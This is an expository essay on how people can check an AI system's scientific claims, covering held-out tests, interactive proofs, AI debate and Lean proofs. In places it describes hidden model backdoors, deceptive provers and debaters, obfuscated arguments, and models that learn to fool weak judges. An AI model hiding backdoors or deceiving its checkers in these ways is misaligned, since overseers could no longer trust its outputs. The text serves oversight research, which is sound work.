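The last two figures don't depend on the length of the rules, so they are the same for a 100-bit rule as for a neural network with a trillion adjustable numbers. In the first row, the chemist has to allow for every rule that the search might have chosen because it happened to fit. In the other two, nobody chose a rule by looking at the test molecules, so only the rules being tested can pass by luck. People can therefore check the predictions of an explanation they can't read, and with fairly little effort.

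The figure of 460 applies to a rule that makes no mistakes on the test, but most useful rules make some. To learn an imperfect rule's error rate to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, the chemist would need about 26,500 held-out examples by the standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality).

The 99% is also easy to misread. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the philosopher of science Sterkenburg (2023) warns that guarantees like these describe a method before anyone draws the sample, not the probability that a rule which has just passed is a good one. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,001 rules, of which one is good and the rest have error rates just above 1%. If the chemist tests each on its own 460 fresh molecules, the good rule will probably pass, but so will about 98 of the others. Someone who picks a rule from those that passed will nearly always get a bad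 one. This is easy to fix, at least in this example. If the chemist treats all 10,001 rules as one set, the requirement rises to about 1,380 examples, and there is then at most a 1% chance that any bad rule passes. But a chemist who hears only about the rules that passed won't know how many to allow for.

### Using the same held-out data again

Held-out data gradually lose their value if the results influence what gets tested next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a held-out test is valid because the rule being tested is independent of the test data. Testing 1,000 rules on the same data is fine if they were all fixed beforehand, because a simple statistical correction can account for their number. But if a searcher sees the scores and then designs another rule, that rule depends on the test data, and the simple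 correction no longer applies.

In an extreme case, someone labels 1,000 held-out examples by tossing a coin, so there is nothing to learn. A system submits 1,000 rules that also guess at random, and the checker reports each rule's score. By luck, some score slightly above half and others slightly below. The system reverses every answer of each rule that scored below half, then combines all 1,000 rules by majority vote. The combined rule will get about 79% of the held-out examples right, but only 50% of new ones.

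This can happen without anyone cheating. Dwork and colleagues mention researchers who use held-out data to tune a program's settings, and competitions such as ImageNet, whose entrants label photographs and test against the same images many times. They also describe a simulation by the statistician David Freedman. He picked out the variables that seemed related to an outcome, fitted a formula to them on the same data, and got apparently significant relationships where none existed.

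One repair is to limit what the searcher learns. Dwork and colleagues observe that if all the feedback so far fits into k bits, it can have led the searcher to at most 2ᵏ different next steps. Putting 2ᵏ in place of |H| in the Occam bound shows that each bit of feedback requires about 69 more examples, the same as a bit of rule length. The system in the coin-tossing case used 1,000 bits, each recording whether one rule scored above or below half, so trusting even an error-free rule after that much feedback would take nearly 70,000 examples. But a checker who answers only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass, reveals very little. The searcher's hundredth attempt can depend only on the fact that the first 99 failed. So 1,000 attempts still need only 1,150 examples, even if the searcher invents each rule after hearing about the last.

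Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, lets researchers learn more than this. A researcher develops a rule on training data and submits it to a program, which compares the rule's average score on the training data with its average score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program only confirms that they are. If they differ, the researcher has overfitted, meaning that the rule has matched accidents of the training data, and the program returns the held-out score with random noise added. Adding noise is an idea from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out examples, n, provided the researcher overfits no more than roughly n² times. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a companion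 paper, mentions a method by Blum and Hardt that does a similar job for competition leaderboards.

These methods work only if somebody controls access to the data. They can't help when a language model's training text already contained the held-out data or the law itself.

### Causes and changed conditions

All three sample sizes in the table assume that the examples are independent and that future cases come from the same source as past ones. If the 460 examples are ten measurements each of 46 molecules, the chemist has closer to 46 independent examples, which can only rule out error rates above about 10%. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*, reports that experts disagree about how often the assumptions are realistic, and adds that conditions may change after the rule is learned. If all the measurements were made at room temperature, even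 a million would not show whether the rule works in boiling water. Similarly, Kepler's T² = a³ holds for every planet of the Sun but fails for planets orbiting a heavier star.

Using a rule can change the conditions. If doctors notice that patients who take a certain drug recover more often, they may start giving it to everyone, including patients unlike those who used to take it. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, separates uncertainty caused by a small sample from uncertainty that would remain however large the sample. He puts the difficulty of telling causes from associations in the second group, which economists call identification problems.

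Suppose half of all patients chose to take a drug, and 80% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the others. If everyone had taken it, the first half would still have recovered at 80%, but nobody knows what would have happened to the second half, so the overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. By the same reasoning, if nobody had taken it, the rate would be between 20% and 70%. The drug could therefore lower the recovery rate by as much as 30 percentage points or raise it by as much as 70. Records of a million more patients would not narrow that range, even though a rule that predicts recovery from who took the drug would still predict just as well. Narrowing it requires an experiment or a further assumption, such as that the two groups were equally ill to begin with. Manski criticizes researchers in his own profession for often making strong assumptions of this kind to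 get a single number when they should report the range.

### Rival theories that fit equally well

Philosophers say that data underdetermine a theory when a rival theory fits them equally well. Manski quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote that we should not consider a hypothesis probably true just because it accounts for everything known, since two conflicting hypotheses sometimes both do. Mill added that there are probably many other hypotheses that our minds are "unfitted to conceive."

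Even a tiny problem can have an enormous number of rival explanations that fit the data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on rules that turn seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations, into one yes-or-no answer. A network that has seen the answers for 64 combinations can complete the rest in 2⁶⁴ ways, about 18 billion billion, and all of them agree perfectly with the answers it has seen. A random choice among them does no better than chance on the remaining combinations.

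More data would eliminate the rivals in that problem, but in astronomy the observation that could do this could not be made for about two thousand years. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against more distant ones over the year, which is called parallax. When Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth moves, the Greeks could see no such shift, and this counted against him. The best instruments before the telescope could measure angles to about 60 arcseconds. Friedrich Bessel was the first to measure a parallax, in 1838, and the angle he found was about 0.3 arcseconds, roughly the width of a small coin seen from 14 kilometres away. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discusses the case of Aristarchus's proposal in an essay on how scientists recognise progress.

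Copernicus revived the idea that the Earth circles the Sun in 1543. According to Patel, the new system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. Nor was it simpler, Patel says, because Copernicus gave up one of Ptolemy's devices and had to add more small circles to compensate. It did imply that Venus would show phases like the Moon's, which Galileo saw in 1610. But so did the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. The two systems can have the same distances between the Sun, the Earth and the planets, and differ only in whether the Sun or the Earth stands still. An observer on Earth would then see every planet in the same direction in both, so no number of planetary observations could show which system was right.

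Patel says that under a naive rule of rejecting a theory only when an observation contradicts it, people would have had to wait until 1838 to know that Brahe was wrong. That date is too late, because in 1729 James Bradley explained another yearly shift in the stars' positions, of about 20 arcseconds, as an effect of the Earth's motion. But Patel is right that astronomers accepted a moving Earth long before 1838. Kepler's laws had made the Sun-centred system more accurate, and Newton's gravity explained why the planets move as they do, while Brahe's system had no comparable explanation.

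Disagreement with data can be ambiguous too. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be, and astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury's orbit also turned 43 arcseconds a century faster than the theory predicted, so astronomers looked for another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the fault was in Newton's theory. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915. The reasoning was the same in both cases and, as Patel says, was not foolish in either.

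Patel concludes that AI systems can't easily be trained to make large conceptual breakthroughs, because it may take decades or longer to find out whether a breakthrough has succeeded. That seems right for a new model of the solar system, but much less so for a solubility rule that a laboratory can test within a week.

### Whether simpler theories are more likely to be true

When rival theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Some philosophers think this is because simplicity is evidence of truth. Richard Swinburne, whom Manski quotes, holds that the simplest hypothesis is the most likely to be true, all else being equal, and that this basic principle needs no further support.

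In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff gave the idea a mathematical form, in which each program starts with a probability that roughly halves for every extra bit of length. Vitányi gives an argument of this type in *Randomness*. Suppose a 100-bit program prints a string of 1,000 bits. The chance of getting the string directly from 1,000 coin tosses is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The chance of getting a program from coin tosses that makes a computer print the string is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. So the string is about 2⁹⁰⁰ times more likely to have come from the short program than from pure chance.

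This is a convincing reason to think that a highly regular string has some cause, but a much weaker reason to prefer a 100-bit explanation to a 110-bit one. The calculation favours the shorter explanation by about a thousand to one only because it assumes that programs are generated by coin tosses, which already favours short ones. As Sterkenburg points out, a hypothesis that is simple in one language can also be complex in another.

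The Occam bound doesn't show that short rules are more likely to be true either, because its proof uses only the number of rules in H. Judea Pearl noted in 1978 that replacing the simple hypotheses in such arguments with any collection of the same size gives identical results. Daniel Herrmann later made the same objection with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from a small set of complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee. A chemist who listed 2¹⁰⁰ rules, each a million bits long, before seeing the data would still need only 7,400 examples, though probably none of the rules would fit them.

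Sterkenburg accepts all this and defends simplicity as a means of controlling error. He treats simplicity as a property of a whole set of hypotheses. A set is simple if it has a low VC dimension, which means it can fit few patterns. Researchers need a simple set if their results on past data are to be a reliable guide to future data. With such a set, they will probably find nearly the best hypothesis in it. If every hypothesis in the set is poor, the one they find will be too, though they will probably be able to tell this from their data. They have to use what they already know about the subject to decide which hypotheses to include.

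Sterkenburg's 2026 paper extends the argument to cases where researchers trade some fit for simplicity. They arrange their formulas in advance into a series of sets, such as straight lines, then quadratics, then cubics. They add a penalty to each formula's error on the data, with larger penalties for sets with a higher VC dimension, and choose the formula with the lowest total. The penalty allows for how far a formula's error on the data may understate its error on new data. The guarantee depends on setting the order in advance, so it fails if someone draws a curve through every point and then declares that curve the simplest option. The mathematics does not show which order is best.

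According to Sterkenburg, Kevin Kelly objects that Occam's razor should help scientists select the true theory, whereas statistical learning theory deals only with passive prediction and leaves out what happens when people act on their beliefs. Sterkenburg agrees with these points but treats them as limits on the scope of statistical learning theory. Kelly's own defence of the razor is that preferring simplicity leads to fewer changes of mind on the way to the truth, in the worst case, even though it never shows that the current theory is true. For example, a scientist who assumes a straight line until the data rule it out, then moves to a quadratic, may have to change their mind once. A scientist who starts with the quadratic may have to switch to the line when no curve appears, and then back to the quadratic when the data reveal a very slight curve.

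Manski says he knows of no serious foundation for thinking that simplicity has any bearing on truth. He would prefer scientists to give the predictions of all plausible hypotheses that fit the data.

A preference for simplicity may still work well in practice if the things scientists study tend to be simple. Mingard and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks have a strong built-in bias towards simple functions. When they weakened the bias by changing how they set the network's starting values, the network still fitted its 64 training examples perfectly but did significantly worse on the other 64 when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complex, both versions did badly. This suggests that the preference works where the true rules are simple, which researchers can only find out subject by subject. Sterkenburg's more modest claim therefore seems the safest for a checker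 to rely on. A short formula chosen from a small set fixed in advance needs less data to be trustworthy, but its shortness is not further evidence that it is true.

### What testing cannot find in an opaque model

The 460-example test works on models that nobody can read, but it only bounds how often a model fails on ordinary cases, so it can easily miss a rare fault. If a model takes 64-bit inputs and is wrong on only one, a billion random queries have about one chance in 20 billion of finding it.

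Someone could also put a fault there on purpose. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors showed how a company that trains a model for a client could hide a backdoor in it. With a secret key, the company could make a small change to almost any input and get the answer it wanted. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, the codes that computers use to confirm who sent a message. The model checks for a valid signature hidden in the fine detail of the input, and gives its normal answer unless it finds one. Forging a signature without the key would take an impractical amount of computation, assuming standard cryptography is secure. The client therefore has almost no chance of finding an input on which this model differs from one without the backdoor, however many questions they have time to ask and however they choose them.

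The held-out test correctly measures such a model's low error rate, because ordinary examples carry no signature. But the client can't conclude from the model's answers that it has no backdoor. This construction hides the backdoor only from people who can do no more than query the model, and someone who could read its code might notice the part that checks signatures. For certain training methods, however, the same paper shows that, under a further cryptographic assumption, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who inspects the whole model. A client who needs more assurance would have to control part of the training, or require the company to prove its claims by answering questions it can't predict.

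## How a weaker checker can question a stronger system

Someone who can only feed inputs to a model has almost no chance of finding a well-hidden backdoor. A checker can do much better by making the system answer questions about a claim, and by choosing each question at random after seeing the previous answer. For some kinds of claims, this almost always exposes a false claim, even if the system has vastly more computing power than the checker. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such exchanges in the mid-1980s and called them interactive proofs.

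MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the two conditions that an interactive proof must meet. If the claim is true, an honest prover must convince the checker with probability at least 2/3. If the claim is false, no prover, however powerful or dishonest, may convince the checker with probability above 1/3. The exact fractions don't matter, because repeating the exchange makes errors rarer. A checker who repeats it 100 times, and accepts the claim only if convinced in more than half of the runs, will accept a false claim less than once in a thousand times.

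### The sum-check protocol

Suppose a prover claims that the values of g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ add up to 4 over every way of setting x₁ and x₂ to 0 or 1. There are only four settings, with values 0, 0, 1 and 3, so anyone can confirm this directly. With 100 variables, there would be about 10³⁰ settings. In 1990, Lance Fortnow and three other computer scientists devised a method that would check such a sum in only 100 rounds of questions to the prover.

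Both sides work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The prover first adds up g over x₂ alone and leaves x₁ as an unknown, X. This gives X + 3X = 4X. The checker confirms that the values of 4X at 0 and 1 add up to 4, then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. At X = 5, 4X is 20, so the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20. The prover sends g(5, X), which is 5 + 10X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 15, which add up to 20. The checker picks another random number, say 7, and works out that 5 + 10 × 7 = 75. Finally, she calculates g(5, 7) from the original formula and also gets 75, so she accepts.

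The last column of the table follows a prover who claims that the total is 5.

| Step | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 4 | 5 |
| First line sent | 4X | 5X |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Value at the checker's first number, 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Second line sent | 5 + 10X | 5 + 15X |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Value at the checker's second number, 7 | 75 | 110, which is 9 modulo 101 |
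| True value of g(5, 7) | 75 | 75 |

The dishonest prover passes every test except the last. To defend a total of 5, the prover must send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, which rules out the true line, 4X. Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible numbers, so the checker has at most a 1 in 101 chance of picking a number where the false line gives the true value. If she picks any other number, the prover must defend a false value in the next round, where it again has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping. The prover therefore escapes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

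In general, the bound is the number of variables times the highest power of any one variable, divided by the modulus. With 100 variables, no powers above 1 and a modulus near 2¹²⁸, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. The checker evaluates the formula only once, at the end, but the prover still has to add up all 10³⁰ terms.

Logical rules can be turned into sums of this kind. The rule "switch 1 or switch 2" becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is 1 if at least one switch is on and 0 if neither is. Multiplying this by the same expression for "switch 2 or switch 3" gives a formula that is 1 for settings that obey both rules and 0 for the rest. Summing it over all eight settings of the three switches gives 5, the number that obey both rules. A prover can therefore use sum-check to show, through a conversation with the checker, how many settings obey a list of rules. It can even show that none do, a claim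 for which no short certificate is known in general.

### What IP = PSPACE promises

Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose yes answers have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, as well as claims that no solution exists, such as the claim that no program shorter than 100 bits prints a given string within a time limit.

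According to MIT, Shamir's protocol can take the prover exponentially longer than the original computation. Later protocols, called doubly efficient, keep the prover's work within a polynomial of the original and the checker's far below it, provided that much of the computation can run in parallel. Trying every program can be done in parallel, so a system that had spent 13 days searching through all the 50-bit programs could, in principle, prove to someone with far less computing power that none of them printed the data. A simulation of the planets over a billion years is less suitable because each step depends on the one before. A checker willing to assume that the prover can't break certain cryptography can also use short proofs for long computations of nearly any kind. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that people already use these proofs widely.

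Such a proof would establish that the simulation ran correctly, but not that the time steps were short enough or that Newton's law is the right law to simulate.

The theorem also requires a claim with a precise mathematical definition, and it fails if the computation has to consult a black box, meaning something that gives answers but has no formula the checker can inspect. Human judgement and experiments are both black boxes in this sense. The checker needs a formula because sum-check evaluates g at values that are not possible settings of the switches, as when the checker caught the false total by working out g(5, 7). If x₁ stands for whether a molecule contains chlorine, no laboratory can measure the solubility of a molecule with x₁ = 5.

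Chen and her co-authors look for ways around this with a single prover. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) that no method works for every computation. For example, if a conclusion depends on each of a million measurements being right, the checker has to repeat them all. Chen and her colleagues show that the checker can do much less if the conclusion would survive a small share of errors. If it holds with up to 1% of the measurements wrong, the checker only has to repeat about 460 chosen at random, the same number as in the held-out test of a single rule. The harder part of their work deals with cases where some answers determine which question comes next. In these cases, the prover has to commit to all the answers at the start, using a kind of checksum, so that it can't change them later to suit the checker's questions.

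### Proving that no better rule exists

A held-out test measures how often a rule fails, but not whether a better rule was available. If a solubility rule gets 15% of molecules wrong, it might be the best that anyone could find, or the system might have missed a better one. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) ask when a prover can convince a checker that a rule is nearly the best in some class, if the checker uses fewer examples than she would need to find such a rule herself. They point out that proving a company ran its training program correctly would not be enough, since the company may have used skewed data.

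If the checker already knows that some rule in the class is almost perfect, a held-out test is enough. Otherwise the prover has to show that every rule in the class makes mistakes. This is easy for rules of the form "a patient recovers if the dose is at least t". Suppose 10% of patients took less than 50 mg and recovered, and another 10% took 50 mg or more and didn't recover. If t is 50 or less, the rule is wrong about everyone who took at least 50 mg and didn't recover. If t is more than 50, it is wrong about everyone who recovered on less than 50 mg. So no rule of this form has an error rate below 10%, and the checker needs only a small random sample of patients to confirm the two percentages.

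The checker saves more examples when there are many thresholds, such as a separate one for each of d types of patient. Finding good thresholds takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while checking them takes roughly √d. For 10,000 types, that means 10,000 examples to find the thresholds and 100 to check them, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The checker needs fewer examples because she only tests whether her sample as a whole looks like the pattern of exceptions that the prover described, instead of measuring each type separately. The guarantee is loose, since the rule may make about twice as many errors as the best one. But Goldwasser and her co-authors prove that even this guarantee would take nearly d examples without the prover.

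Another of their protocols lets a chemist delegate the laboratory work. Suppose she wants to be 99% confident that her 100-bit solubility rule has an error rate within one percentage point of the best such rule's. Working alone, she would have to test about 1.5 million molecules, according to the standard formula. (The earlier figure of 7,400 was for a rule that fits all the data.) Instead, she can test 2,120 molecules, shuffle them into a list of about six million, and ask an AI company with a robotic laboratory to test the whole list. The company doesn't know which answers she already has. If more than 0.25% of its answers are wrong, there is less than a 0.5% chance that its results for her 2,120 molecules all match hers. If they do match, she can use the company's data to search for the rule herself. The protocol assumes that a molecule gives the same result each time it is tested.

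In some cases the prover's help barely reduces the number of examples the checker needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every rule calls exactly half of all possible molecules insoluble, and then consider data in which every molecule dissolves. Each rule is wrong about the half it calls insoluble, so the best rule is the one whose insoluble half appears least often in the data. To confirm that a rule is the best, the checker has to learn how common the different molecules are, which takes about as many examples as finding the rule without help.

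In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024) show that checking also takes few examples for rules that depend on only k yes-or-no properties out of a much longer list. The checker needs a number of random examples proportional to 2ᵏ, however long the list is. With k = 5, it needs no more examples for molecules with a million recorded properties than for molecules with a hundred. The result assumes that every combination of properties is equally common, which is rarely true of real molecules. The paper also shows that the checker needs only a fixed number of labelled examples for any class if the honest prover has unlimited computing power, which no real prover has.

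Scientists often make claims of this type. Goldwasser and her co-authors imagine a study finding that people who play the accordion get a certain cancer more often. If accordion players tend to be older, a rule based on age might predict the cancer just as well, so careful researchers would claim to have ruled that out. Similarly, a geneticist who reports that no variant on a chromosome is associated with a disease is claiming that no rule based on one of those variants predicts the disease better than ignoring them all. Verifying such a claim could take less work than repeating the study, but it only rules out the alternative rules that were tested. If the real cause is something nobody recorded, accordion playing may still predict the cancer better than any of them.

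### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Many questions in science call for judgement, such as whether a study's method has a serious flaw. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Suppose system A says that a calculation of a billion steps ends in "yes", and system B disagrees. A states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, and B says which. They split that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check. That step can be a matter of human judgement, so debate still works where a proof by a single prover fails. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time can decide any problem in PSPACE.

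Real debaters have limited computing power, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number has factors, but the test doesn't reveal them. A splits all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false, but nobody has a practical way to find out which, since that would mean factoring the number. If B guesses, A splits the chosen range into ten more, and B will almost certainly end up challenging a true statement. If the number were small, such as 8,633, B could quickly find its factors, 89 and 97, and win.

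In this example the judge could run the fast test too, but most arguments have no such shortcut. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and it came up in their experiments with people. A long scientific argument could easily have the same defect. An expert may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say which of a thousand plausible steps is at fault.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by making A write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. B points to one step, and the judge looks only at that step. The researchers prove that an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

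The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A leaves out one study because of a flaw in its method, and estimates that 75% of people would agree the flaw exists. If B objects, human raters look at that study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The match must be very close because small errors could add up over a long argument. The most favourable assumption I would consider realistic is that the answer's probability shifts by no more than the raters' probabilities do. Even then, the protocol as published requires the estimate to be right to within 1/600, and the judge needs about 20 million ratings to check it. That number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is large. Constants in proofs like this are often much larger than necessary, and the Lean version of the proof has different ones.

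The bigger limitation is that somebody must be able to write out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting a claim into parts, but B now estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of looking for the mistake. A must then pick a part and say whether B's estimate is too high or too low. Suppose A splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. B gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part A picks is probably true, so B's estimate is off by only 0.1. If A splits that part into ten in the same way, B's next estimate is off by about 0.01. A gets points in proportion to B's error, so A gets very few for an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

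B can also defeat some good arguments in this way, by doubting many parts slightly. The paper's guarantee that an honest A will win therefore applies only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. The size of that effect is called ρ. If two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. The chance of losing the majority is at most four times the chance that a typical favourable study is wrong, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold, a 0.1% chance of error in each could add up to certain failure, so ρ is 1,000. The protocol saves work over reading the whole argument only if ρ is much smaller than the number of parts, so it suits a review of many studies better than a mathematical proof.

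B's work also grows very quickly with the number of parts, q. The bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is about a billion for ten parts. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to a mistake in its main theorem. Three of the present authors found and corrected it, but the mistake is some evidence that arguments of this kind are hard to check.

### Experiments with people and models

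None of these theorems establishes whether people, or the AI models that stand in for them in many experiments, judge well in practice. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained language models to make their solutions to grade-school maths problems easier to check. A small model learned to predict whether a solution was correct, while a larger one learned to write either correct solutions that the small model would accept or wrong ones that would fool it. Over repeated rounds, the small model became harder to fool, and the larger model was right more often when it was trying to write correct solutions.

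People with limited time then judged the solutions. As training went on, they became better at judging the helpful model's solutions and worse at judging the deceptive model's. Someone who doesn't know which kind of model wrote a solution therefore can't be sure that the training has made it easier to judge.

In the same year, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without one. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Judges also did better when the debaters had been optimised to be more persuasive, which is encouraging because more persuasive debaters might instead have misled them.

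Those judges had a lot to gain from debate because the debaters could quote from a text the judges had never seen. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which found that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had no extra information. This is a serious limitation for science, where the checker can often read the same paper as the system but has trouble understanding it.

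Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is much like the judge in a consultancy. When the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges are less accurate in consultancies than in debates. In a 2023 experiment with human judges, many of the mistakes happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. This suggests that a scientist who questions one AI system about its own hypothesis should ask another to argue against that hypothesis.

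Results since then are mixed:

- A 2025 study of four oversight games, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises, found that debate worked better than the other three for a given gap in ability, but that all four worked less well as the stronger system improved.
- Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters using a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning went up, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.
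- *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both of which are now old.

The 2026 study of human and AI judges found that people correct their judgements through debate while weaker AI models do not. If this result holds up, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help a human scientist, and would be a poor guide to which method people should use.

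### When the argument is about nature

Some scientific claims suit these methods much better than others. The claim that no 50-bit program prints a certain table is precise enough for an interactive proof. The claim about variants on a chromosome is precise enough for the methods of Goldwasser and her co-authors, if the checker can draw a random sample from the right population. "Inflammation contributes to depression" is too vague for either. Somebody would first have to decide what counts as inflammation, how large a contribution matters and in whom, and most of the disagreement may be about those choices. Debate can start from a vague claim, but the judge has to notice if the two sides give the same word different meanings.

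Debate also assumes that one side will point out the other's mistakes. Chen and colleagues object that the two systems may not be equally capable, and that both may lack a good reason to tell the truth. In the 2023 protocol, people accept A's answer after training unless B objects, so a mistake that both systems share would go unchecked.

Facts that nobody knows yet are a harder problem. In theory, a debate can end with a measurement instead of a human judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues explicitly allow for observations from a sensor. One experiment could then settle a long dispute. But their proof gives the debaters access to the same black box as the judge, so in practice the debaters must be able to predict its answers accurately. A language model may predict quite well whether people will think a study is flawed, but it can't be relied on to predict the result of an experiment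 that is worth doing precisely because nobody knows how it will turn out.

In an 1860 debate about why Mercury's orbit didn't match Newtonian predictions, a sensible judge would probably have chosen the wrong explanation, an unseen planet. The debater defending it could have cited Neptune, which was found after irregularities in Uranus's orbit suggested it was there, while an opponent who blamed Newton's law would have had no better law to offer. The debate would have been most useful if it had established where the unseen planet should be, because astronomers could then have searched for it and found that it wasn't there.

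## Machine-checked proofs

An obfuscated argument succeeds because nobody can find the faulty step. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing a proof in steps so small that a program can check every one. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the steps. A proof that passes is about as certain as anything people know. But it proves only the formal statement, which may not mean what readers think it means.

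### From an argument to an accepted proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing proofs that a computer can check. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. It takes any propositions p and q, along with a proof h of "p and q", and concludes "q and p". The second line is the proof, or proof term. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair, with a proof of p on the left and a proof of q on the right. The term pairs the two halves of h in the opposite order.

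Lean checks this the way many programming languages check data types. A program that requires a number rejects a word. In Lean, each proposition is a type and its proofs are the items of that type, so Lean rejects a proof of p where a proof of q is required. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves and written ⟨h.left, h.right⟩, Lean would have reported an error, because the left half would be a proof of p where the statement requires a proof of q. Lean checks proofs of famous theorems in the same way, but their terms are far larger.

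Few people write proof terms by hand. They write commands called tactics, such as `simp`, which tries to simplify the goal using known results, and the tactics search for a term. A fairly small program called the kernel then makes the final check. According to MIT's lecture notes on Lean, the kernel is the only component users have to trust, and everything else, including code from a language model, counts as untrusted search. An AI system that starts with an argument in English can therefore work by trial and error. It writes some Lean, reads the error messages and revises until the kernel accepts the result, and the failed attempts don't affect the validity of the final proof.

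The kernel also accepts whatever the author declares as an axiom. Someone could write

```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

and the kernel would raise no objection, because the second line does follow from the first. The word `sorry`, which authors use in place of a proof they haven't written yet, has much the same effect, although Lean prints a warning. Someone checking a theorem should therefore ask Lean which axioms it depends on, using the command `#print axioms`.

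`swap` uses no axioms. Most advanced mathematics in Lean uses up to three. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. `Classical.choice` provides an item from any type that isn't empty. Mathematicians rely on equivalents of all three every day, but an unfamiliar fourth axiom in the list would be a reason to read the code.

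When the kernel accepts `swap`, this establishes that "q and p" follows from "p and q" for any p and q, but not that p or q is true. The kernel doesn't check what the theorem's name means, so it would also have accepted the theorem under the name `TheRiemannHypothesis`. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns about misleading names. It adds that Lean's syntax is flexible enough for someone to redefine the natural numbers, or their basic operations, and then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't.

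### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

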